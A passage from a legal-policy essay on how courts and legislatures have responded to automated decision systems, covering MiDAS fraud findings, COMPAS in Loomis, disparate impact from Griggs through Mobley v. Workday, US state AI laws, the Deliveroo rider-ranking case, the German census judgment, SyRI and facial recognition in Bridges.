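Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used a program to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. It used simple logic trees to find discrepancies between what claimants and their employers had reported, then sent the claimants multiple-choice questions, often through online accounts they no longer used. If a claimant did not answer satisfactorily, the program recorded fraud, in many cases without staff reviewing the file. Claimants then owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times as much, which the agency collected from their wages and tax refunds.

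The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement up to August 2015, and concluded that 93% were wrong. Among findings in which staff had played some part, about 44% were wrong. Both figures cover only fraud findings, not everything MiDAS did, and a person wrongly accused of fraud might still have been overpaid through an honest mistake. The lower error rate suggests that involving staff helped, but much less than a thorough check would have.

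One of the accused, Grant Bauserman, sued the agency for breaching the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The agency argued that he had sued too late, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the date the agency took a person's money, so his claim could proceed. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for such a breach, unless the constitution left the choice of remedy to another branch of government or the legislature had provided an adequate remedy. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

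Unlike the Idaho, Arkansas and Houston cases, *Bauserman* gave people a route to compensation for past harm as well as a way to stop future decisions. It took seven years to reach that point. While the judges were still deciding whether the victims could sue, Michigan's legislators amended the unemployment statute so that the agency could no longer find fraud solely because a computer had identified a discrepancy. An employee must now examine the facts first.

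### The COMPAS score in *Loomis*

In the cases so far, courts required the government to explain its decisions or make them open to challenge. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted more secrecy in a case about a prison sentence. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the sentencing court received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record and an interview to score the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It compares the person with similar offenders and does not predict what that individual will do.

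Loomis scored high on all three of the tool's scales, which covered pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still relied on the scores, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed sentences totaling six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

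Loomis argued that this breached due process. Northpointe treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so he could not test whether the score was accurate. His lawyer also objected that the tool tied his sentence to the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record attached to the score, and he could argue that other facts made the score misleading. The judge had not seen the formula either, so the state had not withheld anything from Loomis that the judge knew. Bradley also accepted that men and women reoffend at different rates and that ignoring this would make the scores less accurate for both.

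The first of these answers is weak because a person who knows that the tool recorded twelve arrests still cannot tell how much the arrests mattered, or whether the program combined the inputs correctly. Magistrate Judge Smith took the opposite view in the Houston case. He considered a general description of the method and some of the data insufficient when nobody could reproduce the result. The cases probably came out differently partly because the scores played different roles. Houston had a policy of removing teachers with low scores, while Loomis's judge said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool.

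The court did restrict future use. Judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a score must set out these limits, with five written cautions:

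- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
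- Northpointe developed the tool for prison and probation staff to use in decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote in a separate opinion that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She thought the court was mistaken to refuse Northpointe's offer to file a brief, and she would have required sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack, who also agreed with the result, clarified that a judge may consider a score but may not rely on it.

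Critics doubted that the cautions would change much. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings did not show judges how serious the criticisms were or how to evaluate the tool, while judges remained under pressure to use such assessments. The facts of *Loomis* support this doubt. The judge had already read a warning against using the scores to decide on imprisonment, but he still cited the scores when ruling out probation. The company that sells COMPAS, now called equivant, presented the ruling as a decision that the state could keep using its product.

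There is little direct evidence on whether the written cautions altered sentences. The closest study comes from Virginia, where the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined felony sentencing after judges began to receive risk scores. Defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, but judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. Judges also tended to be lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Virginia's judges did not receive the *Loomis* cautions, so the study shows only that scores can influence sentences and that judges sometimes discount them without any formal warning.

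When the Wisconsin court ruled in 2016, some legislatures were promoting risk scores. Bradley listed a Kentucky statute that required judges to consider them, an Ohio law that required the corrections department to choose a single tool for uses including sentencing, and a Pennsylvania law that ordered the adoption of one. The court was therefore more cautious than those legislatures, even though it let the formula stay secret.

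### Verification, openness and testing by statute

Congress had addressed part of the Michigan problem 25 years before MiDAS. In the 1970s and 1980s federal agencies began to compare computer files in bulk, for example checking welfare rolls against payrolls to find people claiming benefits improperly. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency may not cut or stop someone's federal benefits because of such a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given them time to contest it. The act also required written agreements between the agencies involved and internal boards to review the programmes. A 1990 amendment allowed a board to waive verification for certain data in which it had high confidence.

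The act extended a rule that judges had made before computer matching was common. Its duty to notify people follows the principle of *Goldberg*, and its verification duty goes further. If Michigan had applied the same procedure to its fraud findings, staff would have had to check each discrepancy before anyone lost money. But the act covers only comparisons that involve federal records. Michigan was comparing its own claims with employers' reports, and the programs in Idaho and Arkansas calculated how much care a person needed, without matching records. Congress had written its rule for one technique, so when states adopted others, claimants had to rely on the broader constitutional principle.

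Idaho's legislators took the opposite view of secrecy from the Wisconsin court. Their 2019 law covers tools that estimate whether a defendant awaiting trial will miss court or commit a crime. The records used to build and validate such a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, the defendant may see all the calculations and data behind it. Neither the maker nor the user may invoke trade secrecy to prevent disclosure in a lawsuit. The defendant in *Loomis* could see his answers and his score but not how the score was calculated. Germany's highest civil court had similarly let a credit agency keep its scoring formula secret in 2014.

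The Idaho law therefore counts as overriding the principle in *Loomis*, though it has no force in Wisconsin and does not apply to scores used only at sentencing. It more closely resembles the settlement in *K.W.*, which had opened Idaho's care formulas to the public three years earlier, but legislators may not have taken the idea from the lawsuit. Full disclosure helps a defendant who can find an expert to study the calculations, but a lawyer with a heavy caseload may not have time to look for one. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement that makers show their tools to be free of bias, so the law relies mainly on disclosure.

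More general statutes on government algorithms came later. In 2023 Connecticut required a yearly inventory of its agencies' AI systems, including what each system does, whether it makes or informs decisions, and whether anyone assessed it before use. From February 2024 its agencies could not introduce a system without first assessing whether it would cause unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact (a heavier burden on a protected group). Maryland followed in 2024 with inventories and impact assessments for high-risk systems, and Texas required agencies to report the systems they used.

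No court in these cases ordered an inventory, and it is hard to see how one could have. The Houston teachers knew about their scores because the district told them, and the claimants in Idaho and Arkansas noticed that their care had shrunk. Inventories also help people who do not know that a program has affected them. These people seldom sue, so the courts missed the problem more because it rarely came before them than because they lacked foresight.

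It is harder to say whether the rulings anticipated the statutes on testing. Winmill ordered regular testing of Idaho's budget tool in 2016. Bradley recognised that risk scores needed monitoring, but she made this a caution to judges, not a condition of using COMPAS. Both saw the need after a government had started using the tool. Connecticut's legislators required every agency to assess a tool before its first use in a decision. That assessment concerns discrimination, however, so it would not necessarily have caught the unusable records behind Idaho's budgets.

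## Discrimination by neutral rules and by models

American judges introduced the idea of disparate impact in 1971, in a case about pencil-and-paper tests, and Congress wrote it into statute twenty years later. Connecticut's agencies must now check new AI systems for it. Disparate impact is the longest test in this field of whether a judge-made rule about mechanical selection can last.

### The tests at Duke Power

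Duke Power, an electricity company, employed 95 people at its power station in Draper, North Carolina, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it gave Black workers jobs only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four. That year it opened the other departments to them, but only if they had finished high school. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act began to ban discrimination at work, the company also began requiring new recruits outside the labour department to pass two tests, the Wonderlic for general intelligence and the Bennett for mechanical understanding. Existing employees without a diploma could soon transfer if they passed both. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would fail.

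Willie Griggs and twelve Black colleagues sued. The trial judge dismissed the case, and the appeal court held that the requirements were lawful if they had no discriminatory purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed 8–0 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the company, which paid two-thirds of the tuition fees of employees who wanted to finish high school, had not meant to discriminate through the tests. But he read Title VII as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. In North Carolina, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In an earlier case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates passed a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

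An employer could still use such a requirement if it measured something the job needed. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance, and employees with neither were doing their jobs well. Title VII expressly allowed professionally developed ability tests, but Burger accepted the EEOC's view that such tests had to be job-related. The statute did not mention disparate impact in 1971, so the doctrine came from the judges' reading of its broad text.

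A claimant begins with statistics showing that a requirement screens out one group more than another. The employer must then prove that the requirement is relevant to the job, according to EBSCO's summary of *Griggs*. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that another method would serve the employer's purpose with less effect on the group. The Supreme Court added this last step in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975).

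### How large a difference counts

Burger set no threshold for the statistics. In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that they will generally see evidence of disparate impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose 400 white and 100 Black applicants take a test, and 120 white and 18 Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, a ratio of 0.6, which is well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The employer would have met the rule if 24 Black applicants had passed. The ratio was about 0.1 in the EEOC's figures for the Wonderlic and Bennett tests.

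The four-fifths rule does not account for the number of applicants. If 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants pass, the ratio of pass rates is 0.6, but the gap is only two people and could easily be due to chance. If an online tool passes 50% of 10,000 white applicants and 45% of 10,000 Black applicants, the ratio of 0.9 satisfies the rule. Yet the gap is 500 people, or about seven standard deviations, which chance almost never produces. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and often treat a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. Statistical significance matters more when software sorts very large numbers of people.

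### Wards Cove and the 1991 Act

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court narrowed the disparate impact doctrine. At Alaskan salmon canneries, Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the cannery line, while white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere. By five votes to four, the justices held that this contrast proved nothing by itself, because the proper comparison was between the workers in the better-paid jobs and the qualified people in the labour market. They also required claimants to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. The employer only had to offer evidence that the practice significantly served its legitimate goals, and the claimant had to prove that it did not.

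Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after President George H. W. Bush vetoed a similar bill because he thought it would lead employers to adopt quotas. Legislators named *Wards Cove* in the act as a decision that had weakened civil rights protection, and listed codifying the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from *Griggs* among the act's purposes. The act overrode *Wards Cove* by again requiring employers to prove that a practice was job-related and consistent with business necessity.

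The legislators still required claimants to identify a specific practice, unless they could show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. In that case, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The legislators almost certainly did not have learned models in mind, but the exception suits a model that combines hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can disentangle.

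Claimants who prove only a disparate impact cannot recover compensatory or punitive damages under the act. The act also left age discrimination under the older case law. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that workers could bring disparate impact claims over age, but that the narrower *Wards Cove* reading still applied to those claims.

The principle of *Griggs* has lasted for more than fifty years, but the Supreme Court weakened it within eighteen years of creating it, and Congress had to restore it by statute.

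### What the doctrine did not foresee

*Griggs* lets a claimant challenge a test based on its results, without knowing how it works. This helps claimants challenge software, which can discriminate without any record of race or sex. In the early 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to decide which applicants to interview. Its designer had set the weights to reproduce the choices of earlier human selectors. The application form did not ask about race, so the program relied on names and places of birth, and it marked down women and people with non-European names. Two staff members reported the problem, and in 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that the school had discriminated, though no British court had examined the program.

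A model can learn to use substitutes for a protected trait such as sex without anyone choosing them. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment tool because it downgraded CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had been trained mostly on men's CVs. Removing one revealing word may leave others, such as the name of a college or a sports club.

The requirement to prove job-relatedness is harder to apply to these models. Duke Power lost because it had no evidence that its tests predicted anything. The maker of a learned model always has some evidence, because training finds patterns that predict an outcome. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in 2016 that employers could therefore often justify a discriminatory model as a business necessity. But the strength of that defense depends on which outcome the model predicts. If it predicts whom past managers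 would have hired, its accuracy shows only that it copies their decisions, and a court that took *Griggs* seriously could demand evidence about performance in the job.

Even a perfect model can fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose a job requires a licence that 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants hold. A model that selected exactly the licence-holders would make no mistakes, but it would select Black applicants at only three-fifths the rate of white applicants. To equalise the rates, the employer would have to accept people without licences or reject people with them. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that computer scientists have proposed many numerical measures of fairness, that some are mathematically incompatible, and that a company can choose whichever makes its system look fair. American law avoids some of this difficulty by letting the employer justify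 the gap. But the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different pass marks by race or sex, which rules out the simplest technical fix.

*Griggs* involved one employer and one power station. Duke Power bought its tests from outside publishers, but it set the pass marks and made the decisions, so nobody needed to sue the publishers. Today one vendor may supply screening software to thousands of employers, and the effects on an applicant add up. Suppose ten employers each interview 30% of applicants. If their methods are unrelated, an average applicant has about a 3% chance of rejection by all ten (0.7 to the tenth power). If all ten use the same model with the same settings, the chance is 70%. Employers configure their tools differently, so real figures will usually lie between these two.

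### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, a maker of human resources software, in 2023. He alleges that its screening tools unlawfully rejected him for more than 100 jobs, according to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

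Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so Mobley had to explain why Title VII and the statutes on age and disability applied to it. In January 2024 the court dismissed his complaint because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent, and had not identified the practices that caused the disparity. It let him rewrite the complaint (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

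Before ruling on the new version, the judge asked the parties about a vendor that knowingly sold a tool rejecting everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workforce Bulletin's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her as asking "whether any entity would be liable". The employers might not know about the filter and so have no discriminatory intent, and the vendor, which would have that intent, would not employ any of the applicants.

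In July 2024 Judge Rita F. Lin allowed *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. The federal discrimination statutes cover employers' agents as well as employers. Lin reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which employers traditionally perform. In her view, a program that applied an employer's criteria by rote would not make its maker an agent. She wrote that treating software differently from a person doing the same work "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

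Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting the agent theory, according to Mondaq's *Mobley v. Workday*. Lin also dismissed the intentional discrimination claim but let the disparate impact claim proceed (Fox, Chambers and Hackerott (2024), in *OFCCP Week In Review*). The case therefore rests on the doctrine from *Griggs*, extended to a new kind of defendant through agency law. Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

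In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The claimants also want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination.

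On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, but the company argues that each decides which features to switch on and whom to reject. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that only 112 of the employers concerned had enabled a disputed feature while nearly 500 had not. Applicants to both groups of employers reported the same results, rejection or silence. That comparison is weak evidence of fairness, because people who got the job had little reason to join the lawsuit, but it does make it harder to infer that the software caused a rejection.

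A more serious problem for the claimants is that their data on applicants does not include age, and their expert did not analyse it. Without ages, nobody can calculate the selection rates that a disparate impact claim begins with. The age claim also falls under the pre-1991 law, which is less favourable to claimants, and two federal appeal courts outside California have held that rejected applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

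### Federal retreat

While the case continued, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 23 April 2025 that committed the federal government to eliminating disparate impact liability wherever it legally could and directed agencies to give such cases the lowest priority. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC, which had backed Mobley's agent theory a year earlier, planned to close its pending disparate impact complaints.

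An executive order cannot repeal the 1991 Act, so private claimants such as Mobley can still sue. But they lose the help of an investigator who can demand an employer's records, which an individual applicant seldom has the means to obtain. The order therefore weakens the doctrine most in cases where software makes discrimination hardest to detect.

### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must tell candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit, including the ratio between each group's selection rate and the highest rate. The four-fifths rule uses the same ratio, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5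 and comply. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, both of which are part of Mobley's case.

The penalties reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has rarely imposed them. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had found one breach among 32 companies, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches in the same group. A company can also decide for itself that its software does not substantially assist a decision, and then publish nothing.

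California's civil rights regulator took a different approach. Its rules, which took effect in October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated systems and require employers to keep the systems' data for four years. Those records would help with the lack of evidence that the Workday claimants face. A court may consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, which gives employers a reason to test but does not require it. The rules also define an employer's "agent" to include firms that perform its traditional functions, such as screening applicants, on its behalf. This closely matches Lin's theory, but the regulator published its first draft in March 2022, before Mobley sued, so the two converged from separate starting points.

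Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (AI Law Tracker). Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, a rule that follows *Griggs* in looking at results instead of motives. They must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The amendment bans using postcodes as a proxy for protected traits. Postcodes are the best-known proxy, but a learned model can often recover the same information from other data. The new clause does not mention business necessity, so judges will have to decide whether employers can rely on that defence.

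### Colorado's AI law

Colorado went furthest with SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, but later drew back. The law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unlawful disparate impact. It would also have required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, which businesses criticised as too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. *Griggs* let people sue over disparate impact after it occurred, and SB 24-205 would have added a duty to look for it in advance.

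Colorado's AI law never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, in *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Two months later, the Trump administration still singled out the repealed ban in a proposal against state AI laws (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

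The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, no longer requires companies to assess their systems for discrimination. From 1 January 2027 they must tell people when software will materially influence a decision on matters such as jobs, housing, loans or insurance. Anyone who receives an adverse decision must get a plain description of the software's role within 30 days, and can ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he acts. The legislators budgeted $46,190 for the work in its first year, which covers less than half a post.

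Discrimination claims go back to the courts. A person can sue both the vendor and the user of a system under the state's existing discrimination law, and the court must divide liability between them according to fault. A vendor is liable only if its customer used the system as the vendor had intended, marketed or agreed. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other, or cite the use of software as a defence. Connecticut's similar ban on that defence took effect in October 2026.

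Colorado's rule on vendors is clearer than *Mobley*. Lin had to ask whether Workday's customers delegated a traditional function, while a Colorado claimant need only show that a vendor's system materially influenced the decision and was used as intended. The act does not refer to her ruling, so this rule too counts as converged. Its practical value will depend on whether people use the notices to bring claims. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still objecting to the draft rules for those notices and reviews, and wanted another twelve months to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

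### Deliveroo's riders in Bologna

EU law has a similar principle to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, which applies when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group. A company can justify the rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. EU directives already included this principle when the Bologna case began, whereas the judges in *Griggs* had drawn disparate impact from a statute that did not mention it.

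Deliveroo, a food delivery company, ranked its Italian riders by reliability and participation. A rider's reliability score fell if they missed a booked session or cancelled it less than 24 hours beforehand, and their participation score rose if they worked at peak times on weekend evenings. On Mondays the highest-ranked riders could book sessions for the coming week from 11 a.m., while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m., when fewer sessions were left. Three local branches of the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued.

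On 31 December 2020 the Bologna tribunal ruled that Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminated indirectly against those who went on strike. The system treated a striker like someone who had not turned up. It made exceptions for a few causes, such as a technical fault in the app, and the judge took this as proof that Deliveroo could distinguish between reasons when it wanted to. The company had not explained in detail how the ranking worked, so it could not disprove the unions' case. It had already stopped using the system, but the judge ordered it to pay the unions €50,000. In Spain, a courier's Glovo score also fell when the courier was ill. The Spanish judges used such penalties as evidence that couriers were employees, while the Bologna judge asked whom the penalties disadvantaged.

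In 2019, Italy's highest administrative court stated a non-discrimination principle for algorithms used by public bodies. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bridges* (2020) that a police force should have checked its face-recognition software for bias.

Italy's Legislative Decree 104 of 2022 addressed the secrecy that had hampered the unions. Employers who use automated systems to hire, manage or monitor workers must tell them and their union representatives how the systems work, which main parameters they use and how they measure accuracy. They must also disclose any potentially discriminatory effects of those measurements. The decree implemented an EU directive on working conditions that did not contain this duty, and it does not cite the Bologna ruling. Disclosure would have made the riders' case easier to prove, but the judge had not imposed a general duty to disclose. In 2023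 the government limited the duty to fully automated systems, so a company may avoid it if a manager plays a real part in the decision.

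## When a surveillance system needs its own statute

Most claimants in the discrimination cases had missed out on a job, a promotion or a shift. European judges have also ruled for people who had suffered no such loss but whose data the state had stored, linked or scanned. They held that a government may run a mass data system only under a clear, published rule, usually a statute, that specifies whose data the system uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Germany's constitutional court set out this principle in 1983, in a case about a census.

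### The 1983 census judgment

West Germany planned a full census for April 1983. Residents had to state their religion, main source of income, occupation and means of travel to work, among other things, or face a fine. The census act also let town halls use the answers to correct their population registers, and let statistical offices pass the answers, without names, to ministries and other bodies. Parliament had adopted the act unanimously (Rouvroy and Poullet 2009, *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development*). Several citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which suspended the census on 13 April (Deutschlandmuseum, *Stop the census! Badge*).

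Few of the census questions were intimate, but the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) that computers change what a harmless fact can reveal. A computer can keep data indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds and combine them with other files into an almost complete profile of a person. An address and a usual route to work reveal little on their own, but together with a clinic's location and opening hours they might suggest an illness. The court concluded that, with automatic processing, nobody could still assume that any piece of data was insignificant, because its importance depended on how the state could use and link it.

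They also worried that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will act differently. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as that person. The judges derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, people decide in principle how others may use their data. The state may restrict the right only for an overriding public interest, and only through a proportionate statute that shows citizens what will happen to their data. The statute must also include safeguards, such as rules on deletion and oversight by independent data protection officers.

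The judges upheld the census questions but told the legislature to add safeguards, including a ban on sending census officials into their own neighbourhoods. They struck down the provisions on correcting registers and passing data to other authorities, because citizens could not tell from the act who would use their answers or why. The judges had in effect explained how to hold the census lawfully, and the government held a modified one in 1987.

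Germany had data protection laws before the judgment. The state of Hesse passed one in 1970, and a federal act followed in 1977. Garnett, in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*, describes the judgment as giving this legislation a constitutional foundation. The 1977 act aimed to prevent the misuse of stored data. In December 1990 parliament replaced it with an act that protected the individual's right of personality, covered the collection of data by public bodies as well as its storage, and bound authorities more tightly to the purpose for which they had collected it. The government presented the bill as a response to the judgment, so the principle counts as codified, although this took seven years.

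The judges were thinking of central state databases, not private platforms to which people hand over their contacts, photographs and movements in return for a service. They warned against a uniform personal identifier that would link official registers, and they stated that they were deciding only on data that the state requires people to disclose. Their reasoning about linked data also applies well to private platforms, but their remedy of requiring a statute for each use suits them poorly, because companies usually rely on contracts and consent, and no legislature could authorise every use. Legislatures regulated companies separately, first in the 1977 act and later in the GDPR.

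### The Dutch fraud detector SyRI

Nearly forty years later, Dutch judges considered a system that already had its own statute. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, helped the government find people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes. Authorities that wanted to use it formed an alliance and pooled their files. After an agency replaced the names with codes, software awarded points for warning signs, such as a bank balance that grew exponentially within a year, with more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a cut-off, analysts at a government inspectorate examined the decoded file and could have a "risk report" issued, which the authorities could use for up to 20 months.

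Officials were linking files before SyRI had a legal basis. In a project that began in 2005, they used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament wrote SyRI into law with effect from 2014. Several civil society groups then sued the state, and the main trade union confederation joined them.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court applied Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society, which requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion. The court accepted the state's aim of combating fraud. The state had cited 153 million euros of social security fraud and between half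 a billion and a billion euros of welfare fraud, and the claimants had not disputed the figures. The court also accepted that the legislature could choose a tool of this kind.

The judges still found that SyRI failed the fair balance test. The statute listed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that it left out. The authorities in each alliance decided for themselves which of their files were necessary, with no independent review beforehand. The government kept the warning signs and the workings of the software secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It told the court that the software was a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. They accepted that the government was not using self-learning methods at the time, but noted that the statute would have allowed them.

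Nobody had to tell people that a risk report named them, so they could hardly contest it. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The judges did not consider this unlawful in itself, but they saw a risk that the software would link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigrant background, and no outsider could check whether it did. Secrecy had ended the Houston school district's policy of dismissing teachers over scores they could not check, and in The Hague it weighed against the whole system.

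On 5 February 2020 the judges declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. They left in place the more general section of the same act under which authorities exchange data to combat fraud. They did not decide whether the SyRI provisions were clear enough to meet the first part of the test, which requires the state to act in accordance with the law. The ruling therefore adds a second requirement to the 1983 principle, because a system with its own statute can still be unlawful if outsiders cannot check how it works.

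The government did not appeal, but it still sought to link files. In April 2020 it introduced a bill, in preparation since 2018, on data processing by partnerships of public authorities. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024, and the act took effect in March 2025. It gives four existing partnerships a statutory basis for pooling data. Two combat financial and organised crime, one traces unexplained wealth, and the fourth coordinates care and policing for people with complex problems. Opponents called the bill "Super SyRI", and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised the Senate to reject it.

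The court's criticisms of SyRI, the system its ruling ended, helped to shape some of the act's safeguards. A committee advises each partnership on whether its processing is lawful. The partnerships must also explain to the public the patterns and indicators behind their automated analyses, which provides much of the openness the judges had found missing. The legislature did not follow the court on the amount of data. The act brings police, tax and other records together in more settings than SyRI did, which had run only five projects since the legislature gave it a statutory basis.

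### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions. Cameras on police vans or posts filmed passers-by, and software turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. When the similarity score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. If there was no match, the system immediately deleted the measurements. In 2017 and 2018 it may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people of no interest to the police.

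Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that the cameras had caught him twice, near a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition the following March. The first time, the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges had suffered no tangible loss, and the system deleted the measurements of unmatched faces almost immediately, although the police kept the camera footage for 31 days. His claim, which the High Court rejected, therefore tested whether scanning alone needs a proper legal basis.

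The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) also rested on Article 8. The court accepted that the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the law behind it must be. It placed facial recognition between two earlier disputes, one over keeping people's fingerprints and DNA and the other over police notes on a protester's public activities. The technology was new, and it automatically processed the sensitive data of large numbers of people whom nobody suspected.

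On this scale the existing rules were too loose on two points, which the judges called the "who" and "where" questions. One police document allowed the watchlist to include people "where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. Neither national guidance nor local policy set criteria for choosing a location. The judges also called automatic deletion crucial and hoped the rules would require it, not just describe it as current practice.

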